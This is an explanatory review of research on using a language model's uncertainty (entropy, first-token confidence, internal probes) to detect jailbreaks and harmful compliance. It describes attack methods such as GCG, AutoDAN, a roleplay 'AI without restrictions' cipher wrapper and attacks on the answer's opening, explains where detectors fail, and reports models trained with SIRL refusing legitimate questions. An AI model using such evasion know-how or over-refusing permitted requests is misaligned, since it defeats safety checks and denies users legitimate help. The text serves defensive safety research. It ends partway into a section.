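# Can a model's uncertainty about its own compliance serve as a refusal signal?

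## What it means for a model to be unsure about complying

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. Sometimes a model gives real help with such a request anyway, which is called harmful compliance. Several research groups have looked for signs that the model is uncertain when this happens, hoping that a system could detect this uncertainty and use it as a reason to refuse.

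Researchers already use a model's uncertainty to catch invented facts. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) applies a score designed for that purpose to jailbreaks, the prompts that people build to get past safety training. But unlike an invented date, a harmful answer may be something the model has learned well. Whether uncertainty can serve as a refusal signal therefore depends heavily on what the model is unsure of, and researchers use "uncertainty" to mean at least four different things.

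### How a model chooses its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score, or logit, of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often.

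Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose only four tokens are possible. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. A simpler measure is first-token confidence, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. It is 0.97 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

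Confidence and entropy usually agree about how sure a model is, but they can disagree. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with three tokens. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 yield probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001, while scores of 10, 8 and 8 yield 0.787, 0.106 and 0.106. The model is surer in the second case by confidence (0.787 against 0.731), but surer in the first by entropy (0.84 bits against 0.96). Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reverses the confidence ranking, with 0.619 in the first case and 0.576 in the second. So a claim that a model was "less sure" means little without the measure and the temperature.

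Neither number amounts to doubt in any fuller sense. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Intermediate Layers Know* that next-token entropy also depends on the ambiguity of language, prompt length and how the text divides into tokens. For example, a model about to write a story will show high entropy because the story can open in many ways, even when the request gives it no reason to refuse.

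### Refusals and jailbreaks

Safety training changes these same probabilities. Developers reward refusals of harmful requests until openings such as "I can't help with that" become likely after them. A model can therefore be most certain when it refuses. Rubenbauer and colleagues scored the uncertainty of the first ten tokens of each answer, giving more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. For Llama 2 7B, a safety-trained model from Meta, answers to plainly harmful requests scored 0.01 and answers to harmless ones scored 0.14. They attribute such low scores to the model's stock refusal phrase. The pattern was reversed in the later Llama 3.1 8B, where answers to harmful requests scored 0.23 and answers to harmless ones scored 0.16.

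A jailbreak usually wraps the harmful request in something else, such as a story or a role for the model to play. Chen and colleagues use an existing division of jailbreaks into two types, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. In the first, the prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. In the second, the prompt puts the request into a form, such as a cipher, that general training covered but safety training did not. Competing objectives give some reason to expect a conflict between complying and refusing, but mismatched generalization gives a reason to expect none, since the safety training may never come into play. Chen and colleagues nevertheless reported lower first-token confidence for both types, with exceptions.

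Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded also takes judgment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response contains explicit malicious content that meaningfully advances the harm, so mere agreement to help is not enough. Other studies use different criteria, and people disagree about how to classify responses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), two team members labelled 240 responses as safe, ambiguous or harmful. They agreed on 193, and after discussion they left 108 labelled ambiguous. The sample was deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Even so, every figure about "successful" attacks depends on labels whose boundaries are unclear.

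### Four meanings of uncertainty

Benchmarks of harmful requests include demands for copyrighted text, such as the full first chapter of a recent best-selling novel. If the model refuses, a user might put the request inside a story in which a librarian reads the chapter aloud to a patient.

Entropy measures *spread over the next token*. If the novel was in the training data and the model begins to recite it, each next word may be close to certain, so the model complies harmfully at very low entropy. Entropy may also be high at the first token merely because "Of course", "Here" and "Chapter" are all plausible ways to begin a compliant response.

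*Variation in whether the model refuses* appears only across repeated runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreak wrappers, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request 20 times at various temperatures. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Responses to requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. One such request got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones.

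This variation is different from token spread. If a model gives 60% of its probability to a refusing first token and 40% to a compliant one, greedy decoding will always pick the refusing one, so the output won't show the split. A model may also word the same refusal in a dozen ways, which spreads probability over tokens without changing the outcome. Some researchers therefore compute entropy over meanings (semantic entropy) or outcomes instead of tokens. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) computes it over outcomes for small alterations of a prompt that two GPT-4-series models had refused, and finds a median of zero, meaning that the outcome never changed for most base prompts.

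*Doubt about whether the request is harmful* concerns the request, not the model's answer. The novel might be out of copyright, or the author might have posted the chapter for free. Researchers can measure this doubt by asking the model for a harm rating. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked each model separately for a harm rating, a forecast of its own refusal and its confidence in that forecast. A model that doubts whether a request is harmful need not waver between complying and refusing. The models refused requests that Gondil had classed as borderline only 0.3% of the time. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as harmfulness from the network's internal activations, but a middling probe score is hard to interpret. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on one set of harmful requests,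 and it gave harmful requests from another set an average score of only 0.49. Kwon attributes this to the phrasing of the requests the probe was trained on, which means the score reflected a limitation of the probe and not doubt in the model.

*Conflict between registering harm and continuing anyway* is a mismatch between two readings, and it can occur without any doubt because both readings may be strong. Kwon studied an attack that acts on the beginning of the model's answer and leaves the prompt unchanged. It cut a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The probe's average harm score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model complied with under the attack, 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon notes that part of this result holds by construction, because the probe reads the prompt before the attack's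 words arrive. The experiment also shows that the harmful requests the model complied with did not score lower, on average, than those it refused.

Attacks that rewrite the prompt can remove the conflict. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) finds that some seem to work by weakening the model's internal representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) also tracks the refusal direction, a pattern of activation associated with refusing. It reports one attack that suppresses the refusal direction but leaves the harm representation intact, another that weakens the harm representation while the refusal direction activates, and a third that suppresses both.

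For the librarian's chapter, a probe might give a harm score of 0.97 while the model recites the text in all 20 runs, with 99% confidence in each word. Three of the four measures would show no uncertainty, despite the clear conflict between the harm score and the model's compliance.

### How to score a signal

Most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three jailbreaks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The jailbreak scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. When Chen and colleagues treated low first-token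 confidence as a sign of attack, one automated jailbreak gave an AUROC of 0.047 on Vicuna 13B, because the attack made the model more confident than harmless prompts did. The same attack and rule gave 0.890 on Llama 2 13B, so reversing the rule would make detection much better on Vicuna but much worse on Llama 2.

A working system also needs a threshold, which determines its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the small example catches two of three jailbreaks and flags one of three harmless prompts. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead set the threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless prompts in the training data. At that setting, next-token entropy caught 16.0% of prompts from jailbreak datasets within the first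 32 steps of the answer.

Calibration is a separate matter. A model is well calibrated if the claims it makes at 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts N claims into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b. For 100 forecasts by a model of whether it will refuse, the sum might look like this:

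| Bin | Forecasts | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.08. The four models Gondil tested had ECEs from 0.017 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 0.216 (Llama 3.1 405B). Llama predicted refusal far too often, and only 80.0% of its forecasts were correct, compared with 95.7% of Claude's. But once Gondil accounted for bias, the two models' forecasts separated refusals from compliance about equally well. So a model can distinguish the requests it will refuse from those it will comply with, even if the probabilities it assigns are inaccurate.

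### What the studies compare

An AUROC says nothing about compliance unless the positive and negative cases differ in compliance, and in much of this literature they do not.

The simplest design compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Nikolenko and colleagues did this by measuring how entropy at a middle layer changes across the prompt, and they state that whether a jailbreak succeeds is "out of scope". On Llama 3.1 8B, their best measure had a mean AUROC of 0.941. When they replaced the everyday harmless prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the AUROC fell to about 0.35. They conclude that the signal follows the prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. The Llama and Gemma versions they ran are also base models, released without training to refuse, so they can hardly be unsure about complying.

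A larger group of studies compares jailbreaks with ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues do this, as do *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025), whose classifier detects attempted attacks, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which describes its patterns as "independent of output quality". Dang and colleagues likewise label prompts from a jailbreak dataset as positive, whatever the model answered. Rubenbauer and colleagues improve on this design by adding plainly harmful requests, so that a harmful topic alone cannot explain the result. On Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks scored 0.44, compared with 0.12 for plainly harmful requests and 0.15 for harmless ones. But all 50 jailbreaks succeeded on that model, so there are no failed ones to compare them with, and odd wording alone might raise the score.

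Under this design, a detector could perfectly separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts even if the model refused every jailbreak and there was no harmful compliance to detect. Such a detector may well be useful for filtering inputs, but it does not show whether the model was unsure about complying.

Comparing successful attacks with failed ones can help show whether a model's uncertainty is related to compliance, because the kind of request and the kind of wrapper stay the same while the outcome varies. Park and colleagues ran three attacks on four models, with 60 harmful requests for each pairing, and 285 of the 720 attempts succeeded. At every step they computed the compliance-refusal margin, which is the average score of words that open a compliant answer minus the average score of words that open a refusal. The step at which the margin first favored refusal separated failures from successes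 with an AUROC of 0.784 when all twelve pairings were pooled. The average within pairings was lower, at 0.679, and for one attack on Qwen it was 0.519, close to guessing. A simple search for refusal keywords reached 0.748 on the pooled data, so a good part of the signal may come from refusals that had already begun. Evidence from inside the network is more limited. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares successful, failed and harmless prompts and reports a correlation of 0.461 between its best predictor and success.

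Even a signal that tracked success perfectly might be tracking compliance of any kind. Ruling this out requires comparing harmful and legitimate compliance under the same wrapper. In the running example, the legitimate version would have the librarian read aloud from *Pride and Prejudice*, which the model should agree to because the book is long out of copyright. If the signal is equally high for both books, it reflects the librarian framing rather than harmful compliance. The comparison with failed attacks is still necessary, because a detector that only recognised forbidden topics would also distinguish the two books, but would fire just as readily when the model refused.

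Park and colleagues come closest to running both tests. Their rule, which halts the answer if refusal has not taken the lead within five steps, cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. It halted no plain harmless queries, but it halted 46.0% of harmless requests placed in the attack wrappers. A stricter version, which also requires a warning sign in the margin before the first token, halted only 12.6% of those wrapped requests, but it lowered the attack success rate by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original rule.

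## Entropy in the answer and in the middle layers

If a jailbreak raises a model's uncertainty about complying, the obvious place to look for it is the answer. Rubenbauer and colleagues built a detector called SENTRY on this idea. They reason that safety training makes a model's uncertainty low when it refuses, and that ordinary training makes it low when it answers harmless requests. A successful jailbreak pushes the model into text that has little precedent in either kind of training, so they expect its uncertainty to rise, but not if the model has had no safety training.

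### How SENTRY scores an answer

The model generates ten tokens by greedy decoding. A program searches them for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to assist" and counts the attack as failed if it finds one. It then computes each token's surprisal, −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to that token. Surprisal is 0 for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls.

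The program also estimates how much each token matters. It deletes the token from its sentence and compares the shortened sentence with the original, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The token's importance is 1 minus the similarity of the two sentences. The program rescales the importances into weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the score is:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

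Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and importances 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the score is 0.2 × 0.105 + 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.223, or 0.48. With equal weights it would be 0.34. The weighting raises the score here because the least certain token is also the most important.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this a form of entropy, but the formula uses only the probability of the chosen token. If that probability is 0.5, the surprisal is 0.69 nats whether one other token has the remaining probability or 500 tokens share it equally. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 3.80 nats in the second. Since greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, SENTRY in effect measures the model's average confidence over the opening of its answer, so it is closely related to first-token confidence.

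Taking exp(−score) converts a score into a typical probability per token. For Llama 3 8B, the score of 0.15 for harmless requests corresponds to a probability of 0.86, the 0.12 for plainly harmful requests to 0.89, and the 0.44 for jailbreaks to 0.64. Even under attack, the model typically gave its chosen token nearly two thirds of the probability. The scores were similar, at 0.13, 0.11 and 0.45, when Rubenbauer and colleagues let the model write longer answers of 250 tokens.

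SENTRY flags any answer that scores above a threshold, which Rubenbauer and colleagues set at the third quartile of the scores for harmless prompts. An operator can find this value without attacking the model, but because a quarter of those scores lie above it, the detector flags about a quarter of harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, where the threshold was 0.21, it caught all 50 jailbreaks and 72% of its flags were correct, which implies about 19 false alarms among the 100 other prompts.

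The false alarm rate of a quarter holds only for harmless prompts like the 50 used to set the threshold, which were creative, educational and technical prompts written by a language model. Rubenbauer and colleagues also scored Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from a public dataset, counting a prompt as harmless if the answer contained no refusal phrase. The middle half of these scores averaged 0.24, which is above the threshold, so SENTRY would probably flag more than half of the 2,000 prompts. Some of them may have been harmful requests that the model answered, but Rubenbauer and colleagues treat the set as harmless and conclude that 50 prompts generalize fairly well. Raising the threshold to 0.34, the larger set's third quartile, would bring the false alarm rate back to a quarter but miss about a quarter of the jailbreaks, whose lower quartile was 0.33.

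Without the importance weights, the detector's precision on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.72 to 0.53, though it still caught every jailbreak. Removing the weights made no difference on Llama 2 7B and improved the results on Vicuna 13B. Rubenbauer and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that Meta trained to recognize harmful text. It caught half of the jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B and only 2% on Llama 2 7B. But it too was given only the first ten tokens of each answer, which rarely contain anything harmful.

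### What raises the score

The table shows results for all eight models. Each score is the mean of the middle half of 50 scores, and each compliance rate is the share of answers in which the keyword search found no refusal.

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Complied | Jailbreak | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0% | 0.44 | 100% |
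| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 6% | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0% | 0.74 | 94% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 62% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 86% | 0.16 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (8B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 94% | 0.81 | 100% |

Six of the eight models scored much higher under the jailbreak. Falcon did not, but it also refused every jailbreak, so there was no harmful compliance to detect. Its low score fits the idea that models refuse confidently.

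SENTRY failed more seriously on Vicuna. The model complied with nearly every jailbreak, yet its average score was lower for jailbreaks than for harmless requests, and SENTRY caught only a third of the attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, which would leave little for a jailbreak to conflict with.

The results for Mistral and for the DeepSeek model, a small Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, are evidence against that explanation. Both often complied with plainly harmful requests, the DeepSeek model even more often than Vicuna. If a rise in the score depended on strong safety training, their scores should have risen little. Instead, the jailbreak raised Mistral's score about fivefold and the DeepSeek model's nearly sevenfold, compared with harmless requests. The keyword search may overstate Mistral's compliance, because Mistral has no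 standard refusal phrase. But Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used a language model as the judge and found that the same version of Mistral complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

Without a wrapper, Mistral complied with 62% of plainly harmful requests at an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for harmless ones. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% at an average of 0.16, also compared with 0.12 for harmless requests. About three quarters of Mistral's answers to plainly harmful requests would have scored below its threshold of 0.19 and passed. A model may therefore be almost as confident when it helps with a plainly harmful request as when it helps with a harmless one.

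The wrapper is therefore the most likely source of the high scores. For most of the models, Rubenbauer and colleagues used a single wrapper, chosen because it worked best on Llama 3 8B. It tells the model to play an AI without restrictions and to communicate in a "Cipher Code". After every few words, it inserts the name of a color enclosed in digits and mismatched brackets. It also bans apologies and common words such as "it", "as" and "however".

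The DeepSeek model's scores support the same conclusion. Under the jailbreak, their lower and upper quartiles were both 0.81, so at least half of the answers had practically the same score and probably began with the same words. The 50 prompts differed only in the harmful request, so the request had little influence on the score. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not test harmless requests in the same wrapper, which would show whether harm affects the score at all.

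### Refusals and harmful answers to jailbreaks

Another way to reduce the wrapper's influence is to give a model only jailbreaks and compare its refusals with its compliant answers. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, did this for four models with 1,000 jailbreak attempts. They computed the entropy of the full next-token distribution at every step and averaged it over the whole answer.

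| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful answers | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Best separation by one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.02 | 57 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.58 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.94 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.83 | 48 points |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The last column comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any single threshold, between the share of harmful answers above it and the share of refusals above it. On Llama 3.2 3B this is 30 percentage points, so that threshold might catch 65% of harmful answers but also flag 35% of refusals. The two groups overlap a good deal, even though their averages clearly differ.

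Flagging a refusal would do little damage, because the model has already refused. The more serious error would be to flag a harmless answer. Shen and colleagues do not report the entropy of answers to harmless requests, so we can't tell from their figures how often a detector would make that error.

Without this control, the cause of the gap is also unclear. Harmful answers might have unusually high entropy because the model's tendencies to comply and to refuse conflict. Or they might have the ordinary entropy of any detailed answer, and refusals might have unusually low entropy because they are stock phrases, where only a few words are likely to follow an opening like "I'm sorry, but I".

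The theory that Shen and colleagues offer fits the stock-phrase explanation at least as well as their own. They describe a safety-trained model's response to a harmful request as a mixture of learned refusal templates:

P(response | harmful request) ≈ Σᵣ αᵣ P(response | template r)

Here αᵣ is the weight of template r. Since each template allows only a few wordings, the mixture has low entropy. Shen and colleagues add that a jailbreak makes these templates compete with unfamiliar harmful text, and that this conflict raises the entropy. But the templates alone would produce an entropy gap, even if the model had no tendency to refuse while writing the harmful answer.

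Their analysis of individual words leaves the same question open. They found that entropy was lowest at words that express refusal or name a risk, such as "Sorry", "unable" and "illegal", and highest at words that signal help, such as "Sure", "create" and "steps". They interpret this as uncertainty about complying with harmful requests. But a recipe or instructions for assembling a bookcase also contain "create" and "steps", and the model may be just as uncertain there.

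Kim and Kim tested the effect of stock phrases more directly, although they were studying false refusals. They trained base models, which have not been taught to refuse, on the same 256 harmful requests with different versions of the responses. One version opened with a refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explained what was wrong with the request. Another gave only the explanation.

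Llama 3.1 8B was about equally safe whether or not it was trained on the refusal sentence. Both versions complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and their average compliance on four harder benchmarks was 21% with the sentence and 20% without it. But the version trained on the sentence had lower entropy at the first token of its answers to harmful requests. A stock phrase can therefore lower the entropy of refusals without making the model more likely to refuse.

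This doesn't prove that stock phrases account for the whole gap in *Safety Instincts*, because Kim and Kim measured only the first token and did not compare refusals with successful jailbreaks. The training data fits that explanation, though. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that safety datasets use less varied wording than general instruction data. Their token entropy is about 9.18, compared with 12.05, and their diversity of two-word sequences is about a quarter as high. These figures describe the datasets' text, not a model's predictions, but a model trained on repetitive refusals will tend to produce them.

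Stock phrases cannot explain all of SENTRY's results. Llama 3 8B's uncertainty scores were about the same for refusals as for answers to harmless requests, and Llama 3.1 8B's were higher for refusals. Yet the jailbreak raised both models' scores far above either level. The main possible explanations for that rise are conflict and the jailbreak's strange wrapper.

### Training a model to prefer low entropy

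Shen and colleagues did not use entropy to detect jailbreaks. They used it to train the model, in a method they call Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL). The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the reward for a response is its average entropy with the sign reversed, so the most predictable response earns the most. The program then compares the four with one another:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

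Suppose the four responses have entropies of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, which gives advantages of 1.62, 0, −0.65 and −0.97. Training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. If the first is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's probabilities helps preserve its other abilities.

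The method does not require anyone to label responses as safe or unsafe. However, its roughly 15,000 prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, so the choice of prompts supplied some of the information that labels usually provide.

To test the result, Shen and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with 20 attack methods and measured the share of attempts that failed. The main comparison is with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safer response in each pair.

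| Model | Original | DPO | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% | 96.0% | 99.9% |

SIRL beat DPO by 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points. Its advantage was larger on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to everyday requests and gives the original models a score of 50 by definition. The SIRL models scored 47.7 to 51.9, and the DPO models scored 31.7 to 45.9. So SIRL taught the models to resist almost all of these jailbreaks without making them noticeably worse at ordinary conversation.

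The attack prompts in this test came from a program that targeted Llama 3.1 8B. Shen and colleagues also ran three attacks that refine the prompt against the trained model itself. Models trained with SIRL withstood at least 89% of attempts in two of these attacks. The third, a random search, never succeeded against the Llama models, but the Qwen models withstood only 71% to 89% of its attempts. The abstract of *Safety Instincts* reports 89% or more for everything "from static prompts to automated attacks", which is too high for the Qwen models under random search.

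When Shen and colleagues rewarded high entropy instead, the defense rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. Random rewards left it about the same, at 85.2%. So the direction of the reward matters, and training a model towards predictable responses does make it refuse more jailbreaks. This would happen if low entropy reflected a settled judgment that the request is harmful, but also if refusals were the most predictable text available.

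The example responses suggest that the predictable wording of refusals strongly affects their entropy. Shen and colleagues print six refusals from a trained model. All six begin with "I cannot" or "I can't", and five end by asking whether the model can help with anything else. One rejects a request for a theoretical explanation of bribery in university admissions for a sociology paper. An attack program wrote that request, but a student could ask the same thing for honest reasons.

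The reward depends only on the entropy of the response, so it can't distinguish such a student from an attacker. If one of the four responses to a harmless question is a stock refusal, it may well have the lowest entropy and get the highest reward. The reward could also favor the opposite error, because a model that has memorized the librarian's novel might recite it with lower entropy than a refusal would have.

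Kim and Kumar (2026) note in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that refusing harmless requests is a common side effect of safety training. Shen and colleagues found that as SIRL training continued, the models occasionally refused harmless questions and their mathematics scores declined, so they reported results from models trained for only 30 steps. When they weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the defense rate rose to 99.7%, but the score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points. They did not run a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, where unnecessary refusals usually appear.

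Kim and Kim's experiments make that gap more important. With the refusal sentence in its training data, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered only 39% of the harmless but harmful-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 71% without it. Replacing the fixed sentence with 15 different wordings gave 55%. Even "Thank you for asking!", placed before every explanation, lowered the rate to 44%. Repetition itself, which SIRL rewards, seems to tie refusal to superficial features of the request, such as the word "kill".

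A SIRL model also does not use its uncertainty when it answers a user. Its extra refusals come from training. The entropy of its responses fell throughout training, so entropy might be less useful for detecting the jailbreaks that still succeed, though Shen and colleagues did not measure this.

### Entropy while the model reads the prompt

Nikolenko and colleagues looked for a signal that is present before the model writes anything. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

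The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

z = W h

Here h is the hidden state at some layer and token, W is the unembedding matrix, and z is the list of scores. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does at the last layer, and the entropy is computed from these. The probabilities are a rough guess at what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They are rough because earlier layers do not store information in quite the form that W decodes, and Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the predictions.

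Applying the lens to every token of a prompt gives a series of entropies. Nikolenko and colleagues compared measures of the series' level, such as the average, with measures of its trend, such as Kendall's tau. To compute Kendall's tau, they count the pairs of positions in which the later entropy is higher, subtract the number in which it is lower, and divide by the total number of pairs.

Suppose the entropies at five successive tokens are 6.0, 5.0, 5.5, 4.0 and 3.0. The later value is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one (5.0 and 5.5), so tau is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8. If the same values come in the order 3.0, 5.5, 4.0, 6.0 and 5.0, the average is still 4.7, but the later value is higher in seven pairs and lower in three, so tau is 0.4. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between successive tokens that go in a chosen direction. For the downward direction, it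 is 3/4 in the first series and 2/4 in the second.

The direction had to be chosen separately for each model. Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but tended to rise in Gemma 7B. The trend is therefore hard to interpret as doubt about the request, since harmful prompts would have to reduce doubt in two models and increase it in the third.

About two thirds of the way through the network, monotonicity separated harmful from harmless prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. Each mean covers six pairings of a harmful dataset with a harmless one, and individual pairings on Llama ranged from 0.790 to 0.999. Kendall's tau was weaker on Llama and Qwen but more consistent across the three models, with means between 0.752 and 0.798.

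The study is about jailbreaks, but its harmful prompts come from standard benchmarks and mostly ask for something harmful outright. The harmless prompts in the main comparison are quite different in kind and include ordinary chat requests, so a detector could separate the two sets by style or length without detecting harm.

Other results in the same study suggest that something like this is happening. On Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt gave a mean AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, where the network has done almost no processing. At that depth the measure can depend on little more than which words the prompt contains and how many there are. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with a prompt-length detector to future work.

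The first layer's result also weakens the case that the signal is specific to trends in the middle of the network. Nikolenko and colleagues report that average entropy is a poor guide at middle depth. The Llama results support this, with a mean AUROC of 0.663 at that depth, but average entropy reached 0.912 at the last layer. Monotonicity had already reached 0.931 an eighth of the way through the network and hardly changed until the last layer, where it fell to 0.865.

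The collapse also occurred on Qwen and Gemma when the harmless prompts resembled harmful requests. With such prompts from JailbreakBench, the mean AUROC for monotonicity was 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts usually showed the trend expected of harmful prompts more strongly than the harmful ones did. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, Llama's AUROC was 0.090, meaning the detector ranked a harmless prompt as more harmful than a harmful one 91% of the time.

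One of these harmless prompts asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and its tau of −0.667 indicates a steep fall in entropy. Some of the others are less clearly harmless, such as a request for an email that prompts a user for their login credentials, which could easily be used for phishing. Doubtful labels like this may explain some of the overlap, but they can't explain the reversed order.

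Conflict with safety training is also unlikely to explain the trend. The Llama model was a base model and the Qwen model had been trained further as a chat assistant, yet both had the same mean AUROC in the main comparison. If the conflict produced the trend, the Llama model should not have shown it.

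## Confidence in the first words and the margin between complying and refusing

Entropy over a whole answer mixes the choice between helping and refusing with all the choices of wording that follow it. The first few tokens come closer to the first choice alone. A model writes each token on the basis of the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the probability of an answer is a product:

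P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × ...

A response that begins "I'm sorry, but I" usually continues as a refusal, while one that begins "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help. Suppose a model opens with an apology 30% of the time and with "Sure" 70% of the time, and goes on to help after 2% of the apologies and 96% of the "Sure" openings. The chance that it will help is 68% before the first token and either 2% or 96% after it, so the first token removes most of the uncertainty about whether the model will help.

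Automated attacks try to get a model to comply by influencing the first words of its answer. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appends a string of characters to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the string to make the model more likely to open with a fixed phrase, such as "Sure, here is". AutoDAN also makes such an opening more likely, but it uses a readable prompt, which it develops by recombining and mutating earlier versions. Kwon's attack changed only the beginning of the answer and nearly eliminated a small Qwen model's refusals.

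Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, tested how much the first token matters by changing a model's internal activations. They paired requests that the model refused with jailbreak versions that it answered, then copied small parts of the activations from the refused request into the jailbreak. At each step they chose the change they estimated would bring the first-token probabilities closest to those of the refused request. On a Llama chat model, six changes were enough on average to produce a refusal, although the procedure targeted only the first token.

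An answer can also open neutrally. A model that continues the librarian's story might begin with "The librarian" whether or not it goes on to recite the chapter, in which case the first word is weak evidence of compliance or refusal.

### First-token confidence

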